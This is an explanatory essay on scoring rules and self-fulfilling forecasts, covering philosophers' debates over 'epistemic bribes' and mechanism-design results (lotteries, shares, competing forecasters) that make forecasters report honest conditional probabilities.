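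Evidence from real elections is mixed. A study that Westwood and colleagues cite found that turnout was 12 percentage points lower in French overseas territories that used to vote after exit polls had come out. An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast, so a forecast would probably have a smaller effect. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) describes a field experiment that tested whether perceived closeness affects turnout, run during the 2010 US elections for governor. Westwood and colleagues report that its postcards about the closeness of the race had no detectable effect, but add that nobody could check whether voters had read them. Another experiment found an effect among people reached by telephone.

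A mistake on election night in 2018 shows a quicker kind of influence. The website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The Republicans' chance on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) before falling back. The forecast couldn't influence votes already cast, but a forecaster scored on predicting that evening's bond yields would have had some influence to exploit.

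## Whether a rational believer should raise her accuracy by changing the facts

A forecaster who exaggerates for a better score reports something she doesn't believe. If she only wants her beliefs to be accurate, and those beliefs affect the facts, she may have a reason to change the beliefs themselves. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 2013, because many of them use strictly proper rules to explain why some beliefs are rational and others aren't.

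*Epistemic decision theory* treats *credences*, or degrees of belief, as the options and accuracy as the goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, the theory's arguments are inspired by utility-based arguments in ordinary decision theory. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier penalty, which is the Brier score without its minus sign, added up over everything the person has a credence in.

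Early versions of epistemic decision theory assumed that credences don't affect the facts. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, compare this assumption to Leonard Savage's requirement, in his theory of practical choice, that actions don't affect the probabilities of the states they are evaluated against. Someone who ignored Savage's requirement would never turn on her oven. She would reason that, whether she ends up fed or hungry, she is better off not having paid for gas, even though using the oven makes her more likely to be fed.

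### Three beliefs that affect the facts

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves published five cases that test the theory without this assumption. Three of them show the problem.

In *Promotion*, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems unsure of herself, and she can't hide what she thinks. If her credence that she'll be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. A credence of 30%, for example, gives her a 70% chance, and the two match only when her credence is 50%.

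In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and confidence helps him. His chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will, so any credence he has will match that chance.

In *Imps*, Emily can see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child on the grass in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play. If she believes what she sees (x = 1), each has a 50% chance, so the best she can do is to give each a credence of 50%. Her penalty is then 0 for the child she sees and 0.25 for each of the others, or 2.5 in total. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her (x = 0), all ten are certain to come out, and she can predict that perfectly. She is then wrong only about the child in front of her, and her total penalty is 1.

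| Case | Expected Brier penalty at credence x | Lowest penalty at | Credences that match the resulting chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 − 3x + 3x² | 50% | 50% |
| Leap | x(1 − x) | 0 and 100% | All |
| Imps | 1 + 3x − 1.5x² | 0 | 100% |

For Imps, x is Emily's credence in the child she can see, and the formula assumes that her other ten credences match the chances.

Evidential decision theorists evaluate an action by how well things are likely to go given that the agent performs it, while causal decision theorists count only what the action would bring about. In these three cases the credence causes the chances, so both get the penalties in the table. If accuracy is all that matters, both would have Bob adopt a credence of 0 or 100% and have Emily deny that the child is there.

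Evidential and causal decision theorists would disagree if the ten children had decided yesterday whether to come out, using a reliable prediction of what Emily would believe. An evidential decision theorist would deny that the child she sees is there, because doing so would still be good evidence that all ten were coming out. A causal decision theorist would believe that the child is there, because denying it would add 1 to her penalty without affecting what the other ten do. Joyce and Weatherson (2019) note in *Accuracy and the Imps* that Imps is the only one of Greaves's cases that causes trouble for every version of the theory she discusses.

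### The argument for accepting the bribe

Greaves calls Emily's offer an "epistemic bribe". The case for accepting it has four premises:

1. Accuracy is the goal of belief.
2. A strictly proper rule, added up over a person's credences, measures her accuracy.
3. A rational person adopts the credences that she expects to make her most accurate.
4. Emily expects to be more accurate if she denies the child.

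It follows that Emily should deny that the child is there, although she can see it. Most people find this absurd, including many who like the premises. Greaves concludes that the premise about maximising accuracy doesn't capture what people mean by rational belief.

The same argument applies to a forecaster if we replace "belief" with "report" and "accuracy" with "score". It correctly describes what she will do if she cares only about her payment. The philosophers' replies are useful to a principal because each implies a view about which report the principal should have wanted.

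### Counting every proposition about the children

Joyce and Weatherson reject the claim that Emily becomes more accurate by denying that the child is there. The totals of 1 and 2.5 cover only eleven propositions, and Emily also has beliefs about combinations of them. One combination is that there is a child on the grass if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily believes the child on the grass is there, she gives this combination 50%, which is its chance. If she denies it, she gives the combination 0, although it is certain to be true.

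There are 2,048 possible combinations of children present and absent. If Emily believes what she sees, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 that include the child in front of her, and her Brier penalty over all the combinations is about 0.999. If she accepts the bribe, she is certain of one combination and a different one occurs, so her penalty is 2, the maximum for credences that obey the laws of probability. She is also completely wrong about half of all the propositions that can be built from the original eleven.

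The measure makes sense for ordinary forecasts too. In one example, Ankita expects a single storm this week, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Bojan gives a storm a 0% chance every day. The storm comes on Thursday. Bojan does better if each day is scored separately, with a penalty of 1 against Ankita's 1.125, although he missed the storm altogether. If the scoring instead uses the three possibilities of Wednesday, Thursday and no storm, Ankita still gets 1.125 and Bojan gets 2.

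This removes the advantage of complete denial, but Emily can also accept part of the bribe. If she lowers her credence in the child to 40%, each of the others has an 80% chance of coming out, and her expected penalty over the 2,048 combinations is 0.994, slightly less than the 0.999 for believing what she sees. The gain is much larger with a logarithmic penalty on the combination that occurs. Her best credence in the child is then about 6%, which lowers the expected penalty from 6.9 to 4.2.

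Joyce and Weatherson's theorem covers only bribes that require certainty in a maximally specific falsehood, and they suspect that accepting smaller ones will often raise a believer's expected accuracy. In their example, someone rightly has credences of 90% and 50% in two events. If she raises the 90% to 91%, the other event becomes certain. This increases her expected penalty on the first event by 0.0001 and reduces it on the second by 0.25. They leave open whether she should accept this bribe, though they doubt that anyone really could.

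That doubt is reasonable for beliefs, which people can't usually choose. It doesn't help a principal, because a forecaster can choose her report. If the principal scored a joint forecast about all eleven children, the forecaster would no longer gain by denying outright that the visible child is there, but the score would still reward her for understating the probability that it is.

### Refusing to trade one belief for another

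Selim Berker objects to trading accuracy about one proposition for accuracy about others. He argues that whether a belief in one proposition is justified does not depend on whether it helps the person have true beliefs about others. He calls this the separateness of propositions, by analogy with the ethical objection to harming one person for the greater benefit of several. A principal who agreed with him would count a forecast as honest only if the evidence on that question supported it, regardless of how it affected the rest of the forecaster's record.

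Joyce and Weatherson reply that Berker's principle would also let people keep plainly bad beliefs. Suppose Bojan has a credence of 40% that it will rain next week and also 40% that it won't. His average Brier penalty is 0.26, whatever the weather. Raising both credences to 50% would lower the penalty to 0.25, but it would make his credence in the false proposition less accurate. On Berker's principle, it seems, he could refuse to change them because that would sacrifice the accuracy of one belief for the sake of the other.

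Berker could answer that evidence for rain is evidence against no rain, so Bojan has a reason to bring the two credences into line without weighing gains and losses, while the child on the grass gives Emily no comparable reason to change her mind. In any case, separateness can't settle *Leap*, which has only one proposition and so involves no trade-off between propositions. Bob's credence of 50% matches his chance exactly, yet his penalty would be lower at 0 or 100%.

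A principal can't make a forecaster treat questions separately by scoring each one on its own, because a forecaster who receives eleven separate payments still adds them up.

### Fitting the world instead of changing it

Another way to resist the bribe is to ask whether Emily would be satisfied with her choice after making it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced such a test, *ratifiability*, for practical decisions. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) informally describes a ratifiable act as "optimal if chosen". James Joyce took up the idea in a 2018 chapter on accuracy and ratification.

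Whether Emily would regret denying that the visible child exists depends on what she holds fixed. Suppose she has denied it, and all ten children are sure to come out. If she holds their behaviour fixed, she would do better to believe in the visible child as well, since that would reduce her penalty from 1 to 0. If she takes into account that their behaviour would change with her belief, she has no regrets, because believing in the visible child would raise her penalty to 2.5.

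If we hold the facts fixed, the credences that pass are exactly the fixed points: 50% for Alice, any credence for Bob, and full belief in the child for Emily. But a causal decision theorist has no obvious reason to hold the facts fixed when Emily's belief causes them.

Konek and Levinstein distinguish the state of having a credence from the act of adopting it. For them, an act is good if it makes the world more like what the person wants, while a belief is good if it fits the world as it is. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, he has bought the wrong thing. If he buys margarine and the detective writes butter, her notes are wrong, and she should correct them rather than swap his margarine for butter.

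On this account, adopting the false belief may be the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy, but Emily would still be irrational to hold it. Konek and Levinstein point out that many acts can make a person's beliefs more accurate, such as building the Large Hadron Collider or reading her sister's diary. Nobody thinks her beliefs are irrational because she leaves the diary alone. Konek and Levinstein therefore treat accepting a bribe as a practical choice, even if she wants only accuracy from it.

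Their test is whether a person prefers, or given her evidence ought to prefer, some other credal state to her own. Once Emily has accepted the bribe, she is certain that the grass is empty and that ten children are coming, so by her own credences her expected penalty is 0. She therefore can't detect her mistake with a strictly proper rule if she calculates the penalty from her mistaken beliefs. Konek and Levinstein therefore add the principle that a person who knows the objective chances should use them to estimate her accuracy. Emily's evidence still makes the child's presence certain.

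They concede that the principle isn't general, because someone could design a case in which Emily is bribed to misjudge the chances themselves. That is a real weakness, since they set out to show that accuracy alone explains why accepting the bribe is irrational. Their answer depends on Emily continuing to respect evidence that she has a motive to ignore.

Jennifer Carr raises another problem for views of this kind. Philosophers who start from accuracy want to justify rules of rational belief as good ways of becoming accurate. If the rules sometimes require Emily to accept a penalty of 2.5 when she could have had 1, they don't look like good ways of becoming accurate.

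Konek and Levinstein reply that raising accuracy by changing the facts is like trying to give a partner a present she wants by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. This might produce a better match than trying to find out what she wants, but it misses the point of giving presents. In their view, rules of belief are likewise good ways of becoming accurate by fitting beliefs to the world. The comparison is convincing if one already thinks that accuracy gained by changing the facts doesn't count, but the Brier penalty doesn't imply this, because it depends only on the final gap between credence and truth.

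Applied to forecasting, their view supports the fixed-point standard of honesty that Oesterheld and colleagues use. But a principal pays for the act of reporting, so she would need another way to pay the forecaster even if she accepted the whole argument.

### When no belief fits

In a variant of Promotion that Konek and Levinstein discuss, Alice is certain to be promoted if her credence is below 50% and certain not to be if it is 50% or more. Like the social-distancing example, this case has no fixed point. Whatever Alice believes, she can tell that she is wrong. Someone might object that a standard of rationality must be possible to meet.

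Konek and Levinstein reply that practical rationality can be impossible too. In their example, Betsy must choose between two buttons that detect her preferences. If she prefers one button, it pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, button A pays $10 and button B pays nothing. She therefore can't prefer the button that pays more. Konek and Levinstein blame the situation for this rather than the standard of rationality. A principal who accepts their reply should not call a forecaster dishonest merely because her published number is wrong, since any number she published in such a case would be wrong.

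Michael Caie argued in 2013 that cases of this kind cast doubt on whether rational credences must obey the laws of probability. Suppose Alice gives 50% to being promoted and 100% to not being promoted. The 50% ensures that she won't be promoted, so her penalties are 0.25 and 0. If her two credences had to add up to 100%, her total penalty would be at least 0.5, so she gets closer to the truth with credences that add up to 150%.

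This undermines one of the main uses of epistemic decision theory, which is to show that coherent credences are always more accurate than incoherent ones. Konek and Levinstein would answer that Alice is still irrational, because she knows she won't be promoted and ought to prefer a credence of 0 to her 50%. A principal can prevent the incoherent report more simply by asking for one probability and working out the other herself, but Alice still has no accurate report to give.

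## Forecasts that guide a decision

In the social-distancing example, a conditional forecast can be right even though no single forecast could be. If the forecaster reports that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, the officials impose distancing and no outbreak follows, as she predicted.

Her report still influences events, but only through which action the officials pick. The chance of an outbreak under each action stays the same whatever she reports. Boeken and colleagues mention the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts temperatures separately for different air-pollution scenarios, so it doesn't have to predict how governments will react to its reports.

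Paying for such a forecast is harder because the officials see what happens after the action they take, but never learn what would have happened after the other one. A false forecast about the other action can therefore go unnoticed.

### When the action screens off the forecast

Boeken and colleagues call an outcome *forecast-invariant* if, for any given action, its probability doesn't depend on the forecast. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Anyone who knows the action then learns nothing more about the outcome from the forecast.

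Suppose the public also reads the forecast. If people hear that an outbreak is likely without distancing, they voluntarily stay home and prevent it. The forecast for "no distancing" then has the same problem as the original single forecast.

Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues shows that this risk is general. If a forecaster knows only which things can influence which, not how strongly or in what direction, she can't be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists unless the action screens off her forecast from the outcome. If the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the action, people might react to it in a way that makes every report wrong.

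She can sometimes fix this by adding the other route to her conditions. For example, she could give four probabilities, covering each combination of with or without official distancing and with or without public caution. But the officials control only the distancing, so they would have to predict the public's reaction themselves before they could use her forecast.

### What a choice reveals about the situation

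Hidden factors cause a different problem. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be spreading fast or slowly, with these chances of a serious outbreak:

| | No distancing | Distancing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast spread | 90% | 60% |
| Slow spread | 30% | 10% |
| Average | 60% | 35% |

The officials have hospital data on how fast the epidemic is spreading, and they impose distancing only if the spread is fast. The forecaster doesn't have the data. The chance of an outbreak is 60% if the officials impose distancing and 30% if they don't. She will report these two numbers if the officials score her on what happens after the action they choose.

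Distancing reduces the risk at either speed, but the two numbers, though accurate, seem to show that it doubles the risk. The risk is higher with distancing because officials impose it when the epidemic is spreading fast. If they took the numbers as the effects of their actions and stopped imposing distancing, the chance of an outbreak without distancing would rise from 30% to 60%, and the forecast would be wrong.

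Boeken and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. A forecast conditional on an action is then also a forecast of that action's effect. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, allow the principal to have private evidence. The expert gives a separate recommendation and forecast for each piece of evidence the principal might have. Here the forecaster would give one recommendation and forecast for fast spread and another for slow spread, so she would already have accounted for anything the officials' choice could reveal.

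### A lie that the principal never tests

Even if the action screens off the forecast, a strictly proper scoring rule may not elicit the truth. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed this out in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues adapt one of their examples. A company can pursue one of two projects, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. The company asks a forecaster for both probabilities, pursues the project she rates more likely to succeed, and pays her the Brier score for her forecast of that project.

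If she reports 50% and 25%, the company pursues the first project and she expects −0.25. If she instead reports 20% and 25%, it pursues the second and she expects

−0.25 × 0.75² − 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ −0.19

She gains by lying because the second project is more predictable, and she isn't penalized for the lie because the company never tests it. She would gain even more if the second project were almost certain to fail. If its chance of success were 1%, she could report 0% for the first project and 1% for the second, and would expect a score of about −0.01.

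The company would struggle to catch her from her record, because her probabilities for the projects it pursues are accurate and pass a calibration check. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action the principal might take after receiving it.

Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring rule can't solve the problem completely. If the forecast fully determines which project the company picks, no scoring rule gives the forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about every project. Two forecasters might agree about the first project, which the company will pursue, and disagree about the second. Both expect the same score from any report that leads to the first project. If one forecaster's honest report had a higher expected score, the other would do better by copying it. If both reports had the same expected score, neither forecaster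 would have a strict reason to prefer her own.

Markets have a similar problem. Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999, with one market for each possible action. The organiser cancels the markets for actions it doesn't take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could exploit these cancellations. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the markets give solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3.

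If she only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar market and pays her nothing. So she also claims that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, cancels the wind market and pays her for the correction. Under the Brier score she expects to gain (2/3 − 1/3)², or about 0.11.

### When the tested forecast is false too

In these examples, the forecaster at least tells the truth about the action the principal takes. Theorem 2 of Boeken and colleagues shows that an ordinary scoring rule can't guarantee even this if there are no limits on how the principal might respond to forecasts.

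The problem is the same as for a single forecast. If a company has one project with a 50% chance of success and another with a 90% chance, but pursues the better one only when the forecaster gives it exactly 80%, she does best to report 80%, which is a lie about the project the company then pursues.

Choosing at random some of the time doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose the company tosses a coin to choose between the projects half the time and otherwise follows its strange rule. An honest forecaster then expects a score of −0.21, and one who reports 80% expects −0.14.

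A sensible company wouldn't choose projects this way, but a principal often can't control how other people respond to a forecast. If she makes the decision herself, she can commit to a decision rule and design the payment around it. Boeken and colleagues also propose basing the payment on an estimate of the divergence, and Hudson has several forecasters compete.

### Taking every action with some probability

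Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve the problem of untested lies by having the principal choose by lottery. Every action must have some chance, and the principal divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action that the lottery picks. If action a has probability d, its true chance of success is q and she reports p, it contributes

d × S(p, q)/d = S(p, q)

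to her expected score. The probability cancels, so she expects the same total as if the principal could try every action and score each forecast separately. Since she can't gain by changing the odds of the lottery, she does best by reporting every probability honestly.

Suppose the company pursues the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The forecaster can tell the truth or understate the first project's 50% as 20%:

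| How the company chooses and pays | Honest (50%, 25%) | Lie (20%, 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast, Brier score | −0.250 | −0.188 |
| 95% and 5%, Brier score | −0.247 | −0.195 |
| 95% and 5%, Brier score divided by probability | −0.438 | −0.528 |

Even with the lottery, the lie improves her expected score if the company uses the plain Brier score. If the company divides the score by the lottery's probability of picking the chosen option, the lie worsens her expected score by 0.09, the square of her 0.3 misstatement.

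Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who only has time to mark one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the marked question's score by that chance.

This makes the payments very uneven. When the lottery picks the 5% project, the company multiplies the score by 20, so the largest possible penalty rises from 1 to 20. The multiplier for the 95% project is only about 1.05. The company could divide all the payments by 20, but the lie would then cost the forecaster only 0.0045 on average.

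The company also has to pursue the worse project 5% of the time, which lowers its chance of success from 50% to 48.75%. It could reduce the 5% to 1%, but it would then have to multiply some scores by 100. As an action's probability approaches zero, the company's largest possible payment grows without limit.

Having more options makes this trade-off worse. If the company can't afford to multiply any score by more than 20, it must give every option at least a 5% chance, so with ten options it can choose the best one at most 55% of the time. Since the forecaster's expected payment doesn't depend on these probabilities, the company should give the best option the highest probability its budget allows.

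Chen and colleagues prove that a market needs the lottery. If some action has no chance of being chosen, two traders who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any given report, so honesty can't be strictly best for both. With a single forecaster, the principal can skip the lottery after some specific forecasts, but there are always other forecasts arbitrarily close to them after which she must use it.

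The forecaster also has to believe that the principal will follow the lottery. Once the company learns that a project is bad, it has a strong incentive to ignore a draw in favor of going ahead. In the distancing example, 5% of the time the officials would have to allow an outbreak they knew was coming. Chen and colleagues call the commitment "possibly noncredible". If the forecaster expects the principal to break that commitment, she can again lie without being caught.

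The principal doesn't have to announce the odds in advance, as long as the forecaster believes that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the principal will divide by the right probability. To do that, the principal must know the odds. If other people choose the action, she would have to estimate the odds, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether there is an unbiased way to do this.

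A lottery can also help with hidden factors. Suppose the officials with the hospital data chose distancing with a 95% chance when the epidemic was spreading fast and a 5% chance when it was slow, then divided the forecaster's score by the probability of the action they took. The division would cancel the effect of choosing distancing more often when the epidemic was spreading fast. The forecaster would then do best by reporting the effects of the officials' actions, which are 60% without distancing and 35% with it.

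Trying every action also produces data. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster with enough records can learn the correct conditional forecast and keep it when she retrains her model, provided that every action always has some chance of being chosen and that her forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The hospital in the ECMO example never discovered that better machines could save patients below its threshold, but it would have if it had treated a few of them at random.

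Chen and colleagues left open how people could trade ordinary securities in such a market, because a forecaster's payment depends on odds that aren't known when she reports. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a version that gives traders the same expected payment as the scoring rule, though the actual payments may vary differently. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) also describes an insurance scheme that transfers the market creator's risk to a third party. The insurer can cover the twentyfold payments, but the company still has to pursue the bad project when the lottery picks it.

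### Selling the forecaster a share in the result

A principal who wants to take the best action every time can give the forecaster a share in the result. In the simplest version, the company pays her 1 if the project it pursues succeeds and nothing if it fails. She expects 0.5 from the first project and 0.25 from the second, so she wants the company to choose the first.

Theorem 3 of Boeken and colleagues applies to any principal who takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecast. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and the principal pays the forecaster the utility she obtains, an honest report is always among the best, though rarely the only one. For example, reports of 99% and 1% would also make the company choose the first project, so they would earn the forecaster as much as the truth.

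Oesterheld and Conitzer show how the principal can learn more by selling shares at a rising price. This is how the Brier score works with a bonus of 1 for success, which the principal could use to deter sabotage. A forecaster who reports p receives 2p shares, each worth 1 if the project succeeds, and pays p² for them. The price of each further share rises steadily, reaching p at 2p shares. She therefore keeps buying until the price equals her probability of success, and the principal can infer that probability from the number she buys.

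For the 50% project she buys one share for 0.25 and expects a profit of 0.25. For the 25% project she would buy half a share for 0.0625 and expect a profit of 0.0625. She therefore steers the company towards the better project and reports its chance of success honestly. Othman and Sandholm had already found scoring rules that encourage this behaviour when the outcome is either good or bad.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some borderline cases, every proper rule for this problem gives or sells the expert shares in the principal's project. If the principal has no private evidence, the payment has the form

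F(m) + F′(m)(y − m)

where m is the expected utility the expert reports, y is the utility the principal actually gets, and F is a convex function that never slopes downward. This is the tangent formula for proper scoring rules, with expected utility in place of a probability. F′(m) is the number of shares. It can't be negative, since the expert would then gain from recommending bad projects.

The forecaster still has no strict reason to be honest about the projects the company rejects. In the example, she could report anything below 50% for the second project. The company could still choose between the two projects, but it could not tell how much better the first one is.

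The principal also learns only the expected utility of the recommended action. Suppose one plan earns $50 million for certain, while another is equally likely to earn nothing or $100 million. A company that cares only about expected profit values them equally. If an honest forecast of the certain plan paid the expert more on average, he would still recommend that plan when it earned slightly less than $50 million. If the gamble paid him more, he would recommend it even when its expected profit was slightly lower. A proper rule therefore pays the same on average for both, so the company can't use it to elicit how risky the recommended plan is.

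Oesterheld and Conitzer show that an ordinary scoring rule can reward an expert for recommending a bad action. Suppose the best action makes ten outcomes equally likely, and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. In their version of the Brier score, a perfect forecast earns 1, but an honest forecast for the best action earns only 0.1 on average. An expert who wants the highest score would recommend the action with the bad outcome, because that outcome can be forecast perfectly.

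A company that dislikes risk can pay for some accuracy directly. Chen and colleagues prove that a principal can elicit her preferred action if her preferences correspond to a suitable convex function of the outcome probabilities. For example, suppose a company measures profit in millions of dollars and values a plan at its expected profit minus 1% of the variance. By their construction, it can pay the expert in proportion to

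profit − 0.01 × (profit − forecast profit)²

The gamble between nothing and $100 million has an expected profit of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so it is worth 25 to both the company and the expert. A certain $40 million is worth 40, so the expert recommends it. The company agrees, but a company that cared only about expected profit would make $10 million less on average if it used the same formula.

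Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the share scheme to several experts but let nobody sell the project short, because an expert who could profit from its failure would have a reason to recommend a bad action. A market that pays each trader for changing the forecast breaks this restriction whenever a trader lowers the forecast, as it did when traders could sabotage the project.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

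If the principal knows that the best action is clearly better than the others, she can learn more than its expected utility. Theorem 4 of Boeken and colleagues assumes that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than a known amount Δ. The principal pays the forecaster the utility she obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus Δ times a strictly proper score on the same scale.

The forecaster can gain at most Δ from the accuracy score by steering the principal to a more predictable action, but she loses more than Δ in utility by doing so. She therefore steers the principal to the best action and maximises the accuracy score by honestly reporting all of that action's outcome probabilities.

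On a scale where $100 million is worth 1, the gamble between nothing and $100 million has an expected utility of 0.50. A plan that earns $45 million for certain has an expected utility of 0.45, which is 0.05 lower. The company measures accuracy with a quadratic score that runs from 0 to 1, and an honest forecast scores 0.75 for the gamble and 1 for the certain plan.

If the company sets Δ at 0.04, the gamble earns the forecaster 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.53 and the certain plan earns her 0.49, so she recommends the gamble and reports its odds honestly. But if the company thinks the gap is larger and sets Δ at 0.3, the gamble earns her 0.725 and the certain plan earns her 0.75, so she recommends the worse plan.

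A small Δ is safe, but it also makes the reward for accuracy small. When Δ is 0.04, reporting the gamble's odds as 60–40 instead of 50–50 lowers her expected reward by only 0.0004, so she would have little reason to do expensive research into the exact odds. Boeken and colleagues suggest that the assumption of a known gap suits choices about whether to take a bold step, such as a risky operation or marketing campaign.

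The company doesn't need to know the gap if it only cares whether a project succeeds. Adding the Brier score, or any fraction of it, to a payment of 1 for success never makes the forecaster prefer a project that is less likely to succeed. The gap matters when the outcome can take three or more values, because a plan can then be more predictable without being better.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

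These schemes assume that the forecaster cares which action the principal takes only because it affects her pay. This is often false inside a company. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a strategy officer who asks a division head to estimate demand for a new product before deciding whether to fund its development. The division head will gain influence if the project goes ahead.

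Suppose the product would earn the company $4 million if demand is high and lose it $6 million if demand is low. The officer should approve it if the chance of high demand is at least 60%. The head thinks the chance is 50%, but approval is worth 0.30 to her on the same scale as her Brier score. An honest report gives her a score of −0.25. If she reports 60%, her expected score falls to −0.26, but approval adds 0.30, for a total of 0.04.

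Boutilier proposes paying her a proper score minus the benefit she gets from the decision. The officer deducts 0.30 whenever he approves the project, so she ends up with −0.26 if she exaggerates and −0.25 if she is honest. If her benefit also depends on whether the product sells, he waits until demand is known and deducts the benefit she received. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for her has this form.

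The head doesn't need to know the officer's threshold, as long as the officer promises to deduct whatever she gains from his eventual decision. If he used an ordinary scoring rule and kept the threshold secret, she would be less sure that exaggerating would work, but she might still try it.

She may refuse to take part, however, because her payment can be negative and she might get the project approved without giving a forecast. Adding 0.55 to every payment solves this. Her total for an honest forecast is then at least 0.30, which is the most she could gain by staying silent. It would be cheaper to pay her 0.30 when the officer rejects the project and nothing when he approves it, but she would then be indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

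The officer has to know how much the forecaster values approval. Suppose he deducts 0.29 instead of 0.30, which leaves her with a gain of 0.01 from approval. Under the Brier score, a 10-point misreport lowers her expected score by exactly 0.01, so she will report 60% if her true estimate is between 50% and 60%. Approving the project at 50% loses the company $1 million on average, so his error can cost it at most that much on average. Boutilier proves similar limits for more general cases.

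The officer can reduce this loss by rewarding accuracy more strongly. If he quadruples the Brier score, she will exaggerate by at most 5 points, and the company loses at most half as much. He needs the steeper rewards only near 60%, because a small misreport elsewhere wouldn't change his decision.

In Boutilier's model, the decision doesn't affect demand. The officer scores the same event whether or not he approves the project, so the head can't raise her score by steering him towards a decision whose outcome is easier to predict. If his decision did affect the outcome, he could sell the head shares in the result and deduct her private benefit from their payout. The reduced payout plus her private benefit would then equal the full payout, so she would have the same incentives as an expert with no stake in the decision.

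## Making forecasters compete

A principal who relies on one forecaster can get honest conditional forecasts if she is willing to choose projects by a lottery that occasionally picks a bad one. If she isn't, she can give the forecaster a share of her own utility, but then she learns little more than which action is best. Hudson shows that she can avoid both problems by hiring two or more forecasters who have the same information and paying them for beating each other.

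Each forecaster receives her own proper score for the action the principal takes, minus the average score of the others for that action. The payments always add up to zero. Suppose Dana reports p and Eli reports r for an event with probability q. Under the Brier score, Dana expects −(p − q)² − q(1 − q) and Eli expects −(r − q)² − q(1 − q). Subtracting his score from hers removes the predictability reward and leaves her with

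(r − q)² − (p − q)²

A more predictable outcome raises both forecasters' scores equally, so Dana can't gain by steering the principal towards or away from one.

### Two forecasters and two projects

The company is choosing between a project with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. Dana and Eli both know these chances. For each project, the company believes the more favourable of their two forecasts, then pursues the project that looks better.

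A single forecaster raised her expected score from −0.25 to −0.19 by reporting 20% for the better project. If Dana tells this lie while Eli is honest, the company believes Eli and pursues the better project anyway. Dana is off by 30 percentage points, so she expects to lose 0.09 to him.

If Dana and Eli both tell the lie, the company pursues the 25% project. Both have forecast that project correctly, so neither gains anything. Eli can do better by honestly reporting 50% for the better project, because the company then pursues it and he expects to win 0.09 from Dana.

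They could also exaggerate the worse project's chances. If both give it 60%, the company pursues it and each again expects to win nothing. Eli can then switch to 25% without changing the decision, because the company still believes Dana's 60%. He would then expect to win 0.35², or about 0.12.

| Dana's reports | Eli's reports | Project pursued | Dana expects | Eli expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 50% project | 0 | 0 |
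| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 50% project | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | 25% project | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | 25% project | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | 25% project | −0.12 | 0.12 |

Because the company believes the more favourable forecast, one honest forecaster can rescue a good project that the other has given too low a forecast. He can also expose an exaggeration, because the company will still test the exaggerated forecast despite his lower one.

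### The main theorem

An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report. Hudson's main theorem assumes at least two forecasters, all of whom know the true probabilities, and a principal who believes the most favourable forecast. Under these assumptions, in every equilibrium the principal takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and every forecaster honestly reports that action's outcome probabilities.

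The proof starts from the fact that an honest forecaster never expects a payment below zero, because under a strictly proper rule no report has a higher expected score than the truth, whichever action the principal takes. Since the payments add up to zero, every forecaster must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. A set of reports therefore can't be an equilibrium if someone could expect to earn more by switching to the truth, and overstating how good a bad action is or understating the best one always creates such an opportunity.

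Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecaster who gives a single number does best by reporting exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care. If the hospital asks for both risks, she does best by claiming that the extra care would raise the risk above 90%, and the patients still don't get it. If a competitor honestly reports a 20% risk with the extra care, the patients get it, and the dishonest forecaster loses about 0.50 under the Brier score.

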